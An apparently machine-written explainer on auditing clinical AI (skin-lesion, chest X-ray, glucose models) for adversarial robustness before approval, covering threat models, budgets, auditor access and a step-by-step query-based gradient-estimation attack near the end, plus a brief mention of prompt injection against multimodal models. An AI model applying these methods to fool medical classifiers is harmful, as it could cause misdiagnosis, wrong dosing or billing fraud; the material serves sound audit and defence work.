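# Black-box adversarial robustness audits of clinical AI before approval

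## What a black-box robustness audit of clinical AI is

A black-box adversarial robustness audit of a clinical AI system tests whether the system keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. "Black-box" means that the tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, code or gradients (which measure how the output changes with each part of the input). Ordinary customers and most outside attackers have the same access. "Approval" here means any authorisation to market a medical device, such as clearance in the United States or certification in the European Union.

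A clinic uploads a dermoscopic photograph, a magnified and specially lit picture of the skin, to an imaginary service that classifies skin lesions. The service returns "melanoma, 0.93", where 0.93 is the model's confidence. A tester then edits the file, changing each pixel's colour values by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A dermatologist would see the same lesion in both pictures, but the service returns "benign" for the edited one.

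Real products give answers in much this form. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Application for Classification of Melanomas* describes Moleanalyzer Pro, an approved product that gives each lesion a malignancy score from 0 to 1 and classifies it as malignant above 0.5. To avoid a malignant classification, an attacker only has to lower a score of 0.93 to 0.5 or below.

The edited photograph is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone changed on purpose to make the system give a wrong answer, while keeping the input's true clinical meaning the same. The clinical meaning must stay the same because, if the tester had retouched the picture until the melanoma was gone, "benign" would be the correct answer. The limit of 2 steps is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. For original pixel values x and edited values x′, the budget requires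 that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, with ε = 2 here. This is an l∞ bound, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives it as the most common choice.

Without the model's gradients, the tester has to find the right edit by trial and error, and each attempt sent to the service is a query. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that black-box attackers are therefore also limited by a query budget, the number of inputs they may send for one case or in total. Confidence scores make the search easier, because a tester who sees the score fall from 0.93 to 0.91 knows that the last edit helped. Attacks that use these scores are called score-based, and those that use only the final label are called decision-based. Hiding the scores does not fully protect a model, because attackers can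 still attempt a transfer attack, in which they prepare adversarial examples on a model of their own (a surrogate model) and send them to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes attackers who saw only labels from an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They trained a surrogate on those labels, and the hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they prepared with it.

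An attack's threat model is the stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, budgets and view of the outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Accuracy, ordinary variation and deliberate attack

Moleanalyzer Pro's published sensitivity is 95.0% and its specificity is 76.7%, meaning it flagged 95 of every 100 malignant lesions and correctly passed about 77 of every 100 benign ones. These figures measure average accuracy on pictures like those in the study. They don't measure how the system performs when a clinic buys a different camera or someone tampers with the file.

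Robustness to natural variation concerns changes that aren't meant to deceive the model, such as another scanner, sensor noise, blur or a different patient population. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measures the effect of one such change, the hospital a tissue image comes from, on foundation models, which are large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its Robustness Index takes the 50 images that a model represents as most similar to a given tissue image and compares how often they share its cancer type with how often they share its hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above one, which means that the similar images shared cancer type more often than hospital. Calculating the index requires the model's internal representations, so a black-box tester would have to look for the same weakness in the model's answers,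 for instance by submitting slides from several hospitals.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models through their outputs, using 40 types of perturbation across eight kinds of medical imaging. When models answered questions about the images without task-specific training, the medical models' performance fell by less than 20%, while that of Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model from Google, fell by 54%.

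Tests of adversarial robustness differ from tests of natural variation in how the tester chooses the changed inputs. For an input x, f(x) is the system's answer and y is the correct one. A test of natural variation draws changes t from those that clinics commonly meet and counts how often f(t(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is the stricter requirement that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within the budget. A system can do well on average and still fail in the worst case, and random testing is a poor way to find such failures. Finlayson and colleagues explain that adversarial examples are not random, that they occupy a comparatively small part of the space of possible inputs, and that adding random noise does not generally undo them. Their attacks, including black-box ones, succeeded against classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma. More recently, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska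 (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, found that three black-box methods reliably degraded skin-image classifiers.

Because robustness must hold "for every change," a black-box tester can prove a failure with one adversarial example, but a search that finds none shows only that this method found none with this many queries. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the attack reaches its stated goal within the stated budgets. ASR is a lower bound on how vulnerable those cases are, because another method or more queries might succeed on more of them.

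Researchers disagree about how much deliberate attacks matter in a clinic. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, observe that adversarial examples usually come from people who develop or validate models, and conclude that such examples do not occur in real clinical settings. Finlayson and colleagues point to a financial motive. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they paid, which would give whoever submits the image a reason to alter it. The closest existing practice they cite is upcoding, in which providers choose billing codes for the highest payment. Their argument rests on incentives rather than recorded attacks on clinics, but it identifies a plausible attacker with ordinary access.

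In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection: a change found by searching within a distance limit may not resemble anything that happens in practice. They would start from a list of realistic failure scenarios for each task. They also note that the boundary between ordinary errors and attacks is blurring, since a carelessly cropped image or a deleted line of text can change a model's answer much as an attack would. Their objection affects which edits a tester should allow, but a search for the worst case is still useful because a list of expected scenarios leaves out attacks that nobody expected.

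Existing research covers this ground unevenly. Balendran and colleagues reviewed 274 records and sorted the meanings of "robustness" in them into eight concepts:

- inputs that noise or handling has altered by accident
- gaps in a patient's data
- wrong or uncertain labels in the training data
- classes with too few examples
- the choice of features that the model relies on
- the way developers set up and train the model
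- use on new populations, sites or equipment
- adversarial attacks

The review counted each combination of medical specialty, data, model and concept as a separate application, which gave 526 in total. Unintended input perturbations were the most common concern, at 27%. Adversarial attacks appeared only with deep learning, in 15% of those applications, and about nine in ten of these involved images. Only one study attacked clinical notes. The search dates from March 2023 and excluded papers that only proposed a new attack, so the review understates the attack literature and largely predates medical foundation models. Xian and colleagues give a rough picture of those newer models. Of the more than 50 they examined, 31.4% came with no robustness assessment. The evidence developers offered most often was consistent results across several datasets, which a third of the models had.

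### Three kinds of system

The skin-lesion service is an image classifier. Classifiers of signals such as electrocardiograms (ECGs) belong in the same category, because a tester can limit the change to each value in a heart trace as they can to each pixel in a photograph. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes adversarial attacks as small perturbations that leave the content intact but cause large errors.

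Multimodal models, which take images and text together and answer in words, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model reads hidden instructions in text or images as data and then follows them. A limit on pixel changes does not capture this weakness. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports a study of it in three such models, using 52 dermoscopic images under four conditions. Repeated rounds and nine outputs per case produced 16,848 observations. The researchers used few images to keep the number of queries manageable, and they warn that they may have missed smaller effects. An auditor with a limited number of queries must also choose between testing more images and making more attempts on each one.

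Language models answer questions, summarise records or advise patients from text alone, so the tester changes the wording or context. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a test in which 16 models first answered unmodified questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The researchers then stress-tested the models on the questions they had answered correctly. A small change is harder to define in text than in pixels because replacing one word can change a diagnosis. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* cautions that robustness evaluations can drift from clinical reality.

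### From a test to an audit

All the studies so far report tests. A test produces results: this version, under these attacks, failed this often. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reserve "audit" for the judgement that follows, namely whether the available evidence supports a robustness claim, and within what limits. (Other researchers use the word more loosely; the MedQA exercise goes by the name of an audit too.)

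A robustness claim states that a specific version of a system keeps a stated behaviour under stated conditions, and it includes a criterion for passing. For the imaginary service, it might read: "When an attacker may change each colour value by at most 2 steps and send at most 1,000 queries per image, version 3.2 wrongly changes its answer to 'benign' for no more than 5% of the confirmed melanomas that it first classified correctly." The 5% limit is the acceptance criterion. The parties must set it before testing, or the maker could choose a limit that the result already meets.

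Suppose the tester attacks 100 such melanomas and succeeds with 3. The ASR is 3%, which is under the limit, and the test ends there. An auditor would also ask how precise that figure is. With 3 successes in 100, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true rate for this attack could well be above 5%. The auditor would also check whether the tester tried a strong attack or only a convenient one, whether dermatologists confirmed that the edited pictures still showed melanoma, and whether version 3.2 answered the queries. Even a well-supported "yes" would apply only to the conditions tested. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another.

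An auditor may also draw on logs, documentation and the maker's own test results, and may have deeper access than a black-box tester. Owotogbe and colleagues set out what a framework for such audits should support. They derived 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their ratings, and their comments led to a 44th requirement, on components that outside suppliers control. The ratings are evidence that practitioners find the list sensible, but nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

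### Deployed, but not yet approved

A system can be running, and even have paying users, without approval for the use in question. In the simplest case, it is a release candidate, the finished version the maker intends to sell, running in its production configuration with the same image processing, cutoffs and limits on use that customers will get. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from interactions between components, so testing the model alone could miss them.

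An app or chatbot may also be sold outside the rules for medical devices, for example as a source of general health information, and its maker may later seek approval for a diagnostic use. It can be hard for a buyer to tell a product's regulatory status, as the market for skin apps shows. Dermatology Times reports that a task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology reviewed dermatology apps in 44 European countries. The initial search found 1,746 apps, of which 420 met the inclusion criteria. The review found that most available apps lacked strong clinical validation and regulatory transparency.

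Approval also varies by country. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of SkinVision, a smartphone app with European certification, on patients in Basel. European certification does not authorise sale in the United States, so a product can be in routine use in one country while awaiting a decision in another.

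The remaining case is an update to an authorised product. The old version stays in use while the new one, which may have a retrained model, awaits authorisation. Some makers have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a regulator authorises with the device and which lets the maker make listed updates without a new submission. Either way, the earlier audit covered a different version, so an auditor has to check which of its findings still hold.

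Approval follows a similar course in most places. The maker compiles a file that states what the device is for, how it works, what could go wrong and how well it performs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the file. In the European Union, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess medical devices before sale. If the evidence is satisfactory, the FDA authorises the device or the notified body issues a certificate, and sales can begin. An audit fits best after the maker freezes a version and before it submits the file, because the file can then include the report and the maker still has time to fix what the auditor finds. Later repairs can be slow. Finlayson and colleagues expected weaknesses in medical software to persist for years because hospital systems are so hard to update. They note that in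 2013 most hospitals still coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978, although its successor had been out since 1990.

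## Defining the attacker, the auditor's access and the test cases

Suppose the maker of a clinical AI service has frozen a release candidate and hired an auditor. Before the auditor alters any image, the two have to agree on who the imagined attacker is, what that attacker may change, how much of the system the auditor will see, and which cases to test. These choices strongly affect the result. The same service might withstand an attacker who sees only the predicted label and gets 20 tries, but fail against one who sees the predicted probability and gets 1,000.

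### Who gains, and where they can interfere

Money is the best-argued motive for an attack. Finlayson and colleagues, who expected insurers to require an algorithm's confirmation before paying, note that the United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016 and that one study estimated medical fraud at as much as $272 billion in 2011. A clinic gains when the algorithm confirms a well-paid diagnosis, and an insurer gains when it doesn't. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on AI for eye care, retells two hypothetical cases. In one, an insurer that must pay for surgery whenever an image shows diabetic retinopathy adds noise to the mildly positive images to pay for fewer operations. In the other, an ophthalmologist fixes a specially made pattern to the camera lens so that an outside service labels every eye as diseased.

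Attackers stand to gain more per image in drug trials. Regulators increasingly accept imaging results as a stand-in for patient outcomes, and Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimated median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. If an algorithm reads the scans, someone at a trial site could bias the result even when the sponsor checks that every scan comes from the right patient. Patients also have motives, since a finding might qualify them for a drug or a disability benefit, and those who upload their own photographs can alter them without breaking into a computer system.

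An attacker may want to harm a patient without any financial gain. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, consider an attacker who wants to injure a particular person with diabetes. The victim's phone app collects glucose readings over Bluetooth, and a model in the cloud uses them to predict blood glucose and suggest an insulin dose. An attacker who alters the readings in transit can therefore cause a wrong dose without touching the model or the pump. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a public prediction model because the maker of the commercial app they had in mind does not disclose its method. Their experiment is evidence about the attack route, but it did not test how the commercial app would respond.

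Finlayson and colleagues argue that a fraudster may prefer an adversarial example to a sick stranger's X-ray because the swap is easier to catch. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so a payer could detect a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones or searching past submissions for duplicates. An adversarial edit leaves the patient's identifying features in place.

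The attacker's motive also determines which wrong answer they need. Billing fraud usually requires a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the false diagnosis. A saboteur may need only an untargeted attack, which aims to cause any error. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski note that untargeted attacks take much less time.

An attacker could alter an image in the camera or scanner, in the hospital's image archive, or on the computer from which a clinic uploads it. If a language model also reads the patient's record, the attacker could alter that text too. Finlayson and colleagues observe that health systems have no shared mechanism for checking that a message arrives unaltered, and that verifying images at every stage would be very expensive. Elnawawy and colleagues looked for published attacks on the kinds of algorithm used in 20 FDA-authorised AI devices. Most of the devices used algorithms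 with known weaknesses to altered inputs, although they note that this doesn't prove that any given product is vulnerable.

Tools can help an auditor list these entry points. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads a device's documentation, identifies the technologies in each connected component and searches a public database of software vulnerabilities. It then uses a language model to write out possible attack paths. In a test on five FDA-cleared devices, the program identified the technologies without false positives, but only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were relevant, so a person still has to check its list.

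### A threat model for a chest X-ray service

An imaginary cloud service reads chest X-rays. It computes a probability for each of several findings and reports a finding as present if its probability is above 0.5. Some customers see the probabilities, while others see only the final label. The table describes three attackers on this service, using illustrative numbers.

| | Clinic that inflates claims | Staff at a drug-trial site | Intruder in a hospital network |
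|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | "No finding" becomes "pneumonia", which the insurer requires before paying | "Pneumonia" becomes "no finding", so that the drug seems to work | "Collapsed lung" becomes "no finding", so that the film drops down the reading list |
| **Place of alteration** | The clinic's computer, before upload | The trial's upload portal | The image archive |
| **Permitted change** | 2 steps per pixel value (of 255), or ordinary changes in brightness and cropping | 2 steps per pixel value, because staff check the framing | 2 steps per pixel value, because a radiologist will see the film |
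| **Visible output** | Probability of each finding | Label only | Nothing before the attack |
| **Query budget** | 1,000 per film | 20 per film | None |
| **Likely method** | Score-based attack | Decision-based attack | Transfer attack or a blind edit |

The intruder's column is the easiest to get wrong, because someone who breaks into an archive might also open an ordinary customer account and could then query the model and see its probabilities. The auditor should find out how hard it is for a stranger to buy access before writing "none" there.

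### Has anyone actually done this?

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski could not find a description of a real-life adversarial attack in medicine. They searched Google, Google Scholar and PubMed, combining terms such as "ophthalmology", "retina" and "fundus image" with "attacks" and "adversarial attacks", and considered open-access research papers published after 2018. This is a reasonable way to find experiments on eye images but a poor way to find an incident, which might appear in a fraud prosecution, a hospital's security log or a report of a device malfunction. The search would also probably miss cases in radiology or billing altogether.

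More recent publications also discuss the threat mostly as a possibility. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (August 2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, say malicious use could "theoretically" happen. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, include adversarial inputs among the threats to AI devices. Their example of actual damage through a cloud service is a ransomware attack on the company Elekta, which affected cancer treatment at over 170 facilities. This case shows that criminals attack clinical cloud services, but not whether they alter images.

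The lack of reports is strong evidence that attacks aren't happening only if attacks would probably be reported. Let d be the probability that someone would have recognised such an attack and published it by now if attacks were happening. The absence of reports then multiplies the odds that attacks are happening by 1 − d. If d is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of their previous value, but if d is 0.05, they fall by only 5%. For adversarial examples, d is probably low because the edited image looks normal and the wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Elnawawy and colleagues add that clinicians may struggle to spot a device's errors because measurements vary so much between patients with the same condition.

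The lack of reports is evidence against clumsy, frequent attacks, since somebody would probably notice those. Fraudsters also have easier methods. Finlayson and colleagues mention physicians who bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Their argument depends largely on a 2018 forecast that algorithms would gain control over payments and drug approvals. An auditor therefore has no basis for telling a regulator how often attacks will occur. But approval covers years of future use, and the incentives to attack may change in that time.

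Computer security researchers also dispute how attackers work. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the point to network intrusion detection and argues that the practical threat there comes from blind edits, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

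That argument applies only partly to clinics. Outsiders cannot normally query an intrusion detector, and the properties of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker has little freedom to change them. But a cloud X-ray service accepts files from customers, and almost any pixel can change a little without breaking the file. Trial and error can also stand in for gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Apruzzese's observation supports black-box testing, which assumes no gradients. It also suggests including some crude edits, such as recompression, cropping and brightness changes, that the tester sends once without looking at the answers. If those edits succeed, the system could fail even without an attacker.

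### What the attacker may change

A pixel limit is easy to state and for another tester to reproduce, but choosing its size takes some thought. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski report that Ma and colleagues found attacks needed smaller perturbations to succeed on medical images than on everyday photographs, partly because complex biological textures make a model's output sensitive to small changes. A limit borrowed from research on photographs may therefore be looser than a medical test needs.

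The numerical distance between two images is a poor measure of how much their clinical meaning differs. Brightening a whole X-ray by ten steps exceeds a limit of two steps per pixel, yet a radiologist would read it the same way. A subtle finding may occupy few pixels that differ only slightly from their surroundings, so an edit within a generous limit could erase it. Pal and colleagues object that pixel attacks can add fine patterns that no patient or X-ray machine would produce. Real X-rays differ because of positioning, detectors, processing and anatomy, and a limit on each pixel represents those differences badly.

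They therefore built an attack around a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. It works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a short prompt, "chest X-ray image of t pathology", in which t is a made-up word whose meaning the attack will learn.
2. A text encoder E converts the prompt p into a list of numbers, e = E(p).
3. The generator G compresses the original X-ray x, adds noise, removes it under the guidance of e, and produces a new image x̃ = G(x, e).
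4. The target classifier F scores x̃. The attack measures how far F(x̃) is from the wrong answer it wants and adjusts the text encoder to bring it closer.
5. The cycle repeats. Among the images that fool the classifier, the attacker keeps the one with the smallest squared pixel difference from x.

The generator and classifier stay fixed throughout, so every change has to pass through a model that has learned what pictures look like.

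Pal and colleagues measured the attack's effect with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased film above a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.39 on DenseNet, from 0.68 to 0.40 on EfficientNet and from 0.76 to 0.56 on ResNet. For detecting 15 conditions at once, the attack left all three classifiers between 0.44 and 0.49. The edited images also resembled their originals more closely than images from pixel attacks did. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, they averaged 0.91, compared with 0.81 for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard pixel attack that takes many small steps, and 0.52 for FGSM, a related attack that takes one step.

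The study's comparison with pixel attacks is less convincing than its diffusion attack. PGD barely affected the ResNet on atelectasis (0.756 to 0.745), and in one of the 15-condition tests it did less damage than FGSM. PGD normally does more, because it repeats FGSM's step, so the pixel attacks may have had poor settings. The FGSM images were also visibly noisy, so the study doesn't compare the diffusion attack with an invisible pixel attack. It makes a good case for testing realistic edits as well as pixel changes, but its evidence for ranking the two is weaker.

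The attack also needs the target classifier's gradients, which a black-box auditor does not have. The auditor could run the attack on a surrogate model and try the resulting images on the target, or use trial and error in place of gradients. Pal and colleagues leave both options to future work, so their results do not show that the attack would work against a service that only answers queries.

What counts as a plausible change depends on the type of input. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that false glucose readings must stay within the limits of human physiology, or the system may reject them. An attacker who can also see meal times and recent insulin doses can make the false readings more believable. For a system that uses glucose readings, the auditor would cap how much the attack alters each reading and how fast the readings change.

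### Who confirms that the diagnosis is the same

Software cannot determine whether an edit has left the true clinical answer unchanged, so Pal and colleagues asked a clinician. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of those in the 15-condition test. In the other 26.2% of the 15-condition images, the edit may have altered the apparent disease, and a classifier that changed its answer may have been right.

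The attack success rate (ASR) can be much too high if it includes films whose clinical reading also changed. Suppose a tester attacks 100 films and the service changes its answer on 60. If the clinical reading changed in the same proportion of those 60 as in the 15-condition test, only about 44 would count as successes. The auditor should subtract such cases from the successes before stating the ASR and report how many there were.

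A single clinician's judgment is a weak basis for that correction. Pal and colleagues call their assessment initial and recommend using several radiologists and measuring how well they agree. Disagreement is common even on unaltered images. Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists differ on well-defined tasks, and they therefore expect attackers to choose borderline images, where a later review could not easily prove tampering.

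A sounder procedure starts with evidence from outside the image. A biopsy can establish that a lesion was a melanoma, and a CT scan can confirm a collapsed lung. At least two specialists who don't work for the maker then read a randomly ordered mix of edited images, originals and unedited duplicates, without knowing which is which. The duplicates show how often readers change their minds about the same image. If they do so for 4% of duplicates, a change in 4.1% of edited images, as in the atelectasis test, would not suggest that the edits altered anything. The parties should decide in advance how to handle disagreements between readers, for instance by following the majority and leaving tied cases out of the ASR.

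Some images may fool human readers as well as the model. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested one diagnosis model on images from another type of generator, but left open how such images affect radiologists' own performance. An image that misleads both the model and the radiologist is a forgery. Hospitals should worry about forgeries, but guarding against them requires checking where a file came from, because no classifier could resist them by reading the image correctly.

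The choice of test cases follows from the threat model. The billing clinic starts with healthy films and the intruder with diseased ones, so the auditor needs both, from several hospitals and types of equipment. The auditor should include borderline cases, because attackers would pick them, but report them separately from clear cases, where the correct answer is more certain. The maker should not see the images beforehand. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know the test cases can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Public collections such as ChestX-ray14 carry a similar risk, because the maker may have trained the model on them.

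### How much access the auditor needs

The paper by Casper and colleagues is the main challenge to the kind of audit described here. They distinguish several levels of access, including "outside-the-box" access, which is called documentation access below.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it makes possible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Answers to chosen inputs | Tests of the complete product as customers use it | The cause of a failure, and failures that the search missed |
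| **White-box** | Weights, gradients, internal activations and the ability to retrain | Stronger and faster attacks, and study of the model's inner workings | How the developer chose the data and methods |
| **Documentation** | Code, training data, methods, deployment details and internal test results | Better-aimed tests, and tracing a fault to its source | How the running system responds to a new attack |

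Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives partial information about a system's internals. Casper and colleagues classify access to a language model's output probabilities as grey-box. However, if a service shows its scores to every customer, a black-box tester can see them too.

Their central argument for robustness testing is that white-box access makes it easier to search for failures, because a tester can directly compute the gradients that some black-box methods need many queries to estimate. They conclude that white-box audits find more problems, even in a system that customers will only use as a black box. They add that studying a model's internals might provide evidence that a type of failure is absent, but concede that researchers cannot yet do this thoroughly for large models.

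mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a practising auditor of algorithms, rejects all five of the limitations that Casper and colleagues list. An auditor's job, she argues, is to decide whether something is going wrong. Finding the cause and fixing it belong to the engineers, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She cares little what reasoning a system uses so long as it consistently passes a good set of tests. On the charge that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, she replies that she uses all the historical data she can get, and so sees how the system treated real people.

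Most of this also applies to a robustness audit, but the last reply doesn't. Historical records are excellent evidence of discrimination because the people who suffered it are in the data. They contain few adversarial examples, or none that anyone has recognised, so an auditor has to create the inputs. The quality of the search for adversarial examples therefore matters as much as Casper and colleagues say.

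Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give a better defence of black-box access. They regard it as the minimum for any meaningful audit, because the evidence it produces is undeniably about the system itself. It also protects trade secrets, costs less than deeper access and lets auditors run the same test on different products. For a clinical service, it has the further advantage of testing the model together with its input and output filters, which is how customers must use it. Casper and colleagues count the tester's inability to separate them as a drawback, but an attack that works on the bare model may fail once the service has resized and compressed the image.

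Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests have blind spots, such as whether the developer followed good practice. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and an audit can use both. The maker's engineers, or the auditor under supervision, use gradients to search for adversarial examples, and the auditor then sends them to the production service. Any that succeed there are failures of the product, though the report should say that white-box access helped to find them, since an outsider might need far more queries. For makers who fear leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's code on the model without letting anyone copy it, or a secure room on the maker's premises. They also insist that auditors always state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing this.

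Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which raises the question of who carries the burden of proof. In the earlier example of 3 successes in 100, the confidence interval reached 8.5%, above the 5% limit. That evidence is insufficient if the maker must prove that the rate is below 5%, but the service passes if the auditor must prove that it is above 5%. The parties need to agree on who carries the burden before they know the results.

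### Setting up the test

An auditor needs written permission, because an unannounced attack may breach the terms of service and look like a crime. The maker's permission may not be enough, since many clinical services run on computers that the maker rents. Chase and colleagues note that makers find it hard to carry out security tests on cloud resources that other companies manage, and must follow rules of engagement when they do. Sending unusual X-rays through the normal upload route is less intrusive than probing the servers, but sending 100,000 in an afternoon could resemble an attempt to overwhelm the service. The agreement should therefore set a maximum upload rate, name someone to call, and specify when testing must stop.

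Testing the production configuration is difficult because the maker may need to exempt the auditor from limits and alarms that normally block repeated uploads, and those alarms are part of the defence. The auditor can first run the attack with the exemption to learn whether the model is vulnerable, then repeat a sample of it from an ordinary account to see whether anyone notices.

The system must also stay the same throughout the audit. Chase and colleagues contrast locked systems, which learn only during development, with adaptive ones, which continue to learn in use. An adaptive system could change between tests, and the auditor's altered images could even end up in its training data. The maker should switch learning off for the test and log the version number with each answer. The auditor can check for unexplained changes in the answers by submitting the same few unaltered images every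 morning.

Protecting patient privacy takes more than deleting names. If an X-ray is as individual as a fingerprint, someone who holds another image of the same patient may be able to match the two. The agreement should specify who stores the test images, for how long, and whether the cloud service may keep copies.

Finally, the auditor has to know how much the service's outputs vary when nobody is attacking it. Chase and colleagues warn that many AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs. Suppose the service gives a wrong label at random for one in every 1,000 submissions of the same film. Over 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who stopped at the first wrong label and counted it as a success would report a success rate of about 63% even if the attack had no effect.

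Repeated submissions guard against this. The auditor submits each original film many times before the attack, then resubmits both the original and the supposed adversarial example afterwards, perhaps 20 times each. The attack counts as successful only if the model's answer is usually wrong for the edited film and usually right for the original. The query budget should allow for these repeats separately from the attacker's queries.

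All of this assumes that the model's maker will cooperate. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski had used several commercial models in earlier research and repeatedly proposed joint studies in which they would attack those models. They explained that a successful attack would show how to improve a product and would not discredit it, but none of the companies agreed. The researchers considered sending altered images through the companies' ordinary interfaces, but a dozen or so apparently identical photographs might have attracted attention, the cost was high, and they could not have published the results. They instead used a non-commercial model from another research group.

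## Attacks that learn from the service's answers

Once the auditor has permission and a fixed version to test, they can start searching for adversarial examples. The standard public algorithms all use the service's answer to one altered image to choose the next alteration. Score-based algorithms usually need far fewer queries than decision-based ones.

Consider the clinic that wants the chest X-ray service to report pneumonia on healthy films. The service returns a pneumonia probability of 0.08 for one such film. The clinic has to raise this above 0.5 without changing any pixel value by more than 2 steps out of 255. Let F(x) be the probability of pneumonia that the service returns for image x.

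### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

If the clinic had the model's weights, it could compute the gradient of F and change every pixel in the direction that raises F. Without them, it could estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel value up and down in turn and measuring F, but that is far too slow to be practical. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, calculate that one such estimate takes 536,406 queries for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

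Their own method slightly changes all the pixels at once. The tester supplies the original image x₀, the perturbation budget ε, the noise size σ, the step size η and the number of pairs, m, then starts from x = x₀.

1. Draw a random pattern uᵢ as large as the image, taking each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Send x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ, and record how much F differs between them.
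3. After m pairs, compute g = (1/(2σm)) Σ uᵢ [F(x+σuᵢ) − F(x−σuᵢ)].
4. Move every pixel value by η in the direction of g's sign, so that x becomes x + η·sign(g). (To lower F, subtract instead.)
5. Project the image back into the budget by resetting any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. Values must also stay between black and white.
6. Return to step 1, and stop when the service gives the wanted answer or the queries run out.

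For small σ, the difference in step 2 is about 2σ(uᵢ·∇F), where ∇F is the true gradient. So each pattern's weight in the average is proportional to how steeply F rises along it, and the average approaches ∇F as m grows. With 50 pairs and an image of 268,203 values, g is a very rough estimate, but it only has to be right often enough for many small steps to add up.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. For each of 1,000 photographs, they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the classifier give it. They succeeded in 99.2% of cases, with a median of 11,550 queries. They could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps out of 255, so the clinic's limit of 2 steps is much tighter. But the clinic only has to move one probability past 0.5, while they had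 to get one particular label out of 1,000.

They also adapted the attack to services that return less information. If a service shows a score for its top label only, the tester starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and gradually makes it more like the original while keeping that label. This succeeded for 93.6% of the photographs, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same approach to make Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, label a photograph of skiers as a dog. If a service shows no scores, the tester sends noisy copies of each image and uses how often the wanted label still appears as a substitute for the score. The median then rose to 2.7 million queries, about 230 times the number needed with full scores.

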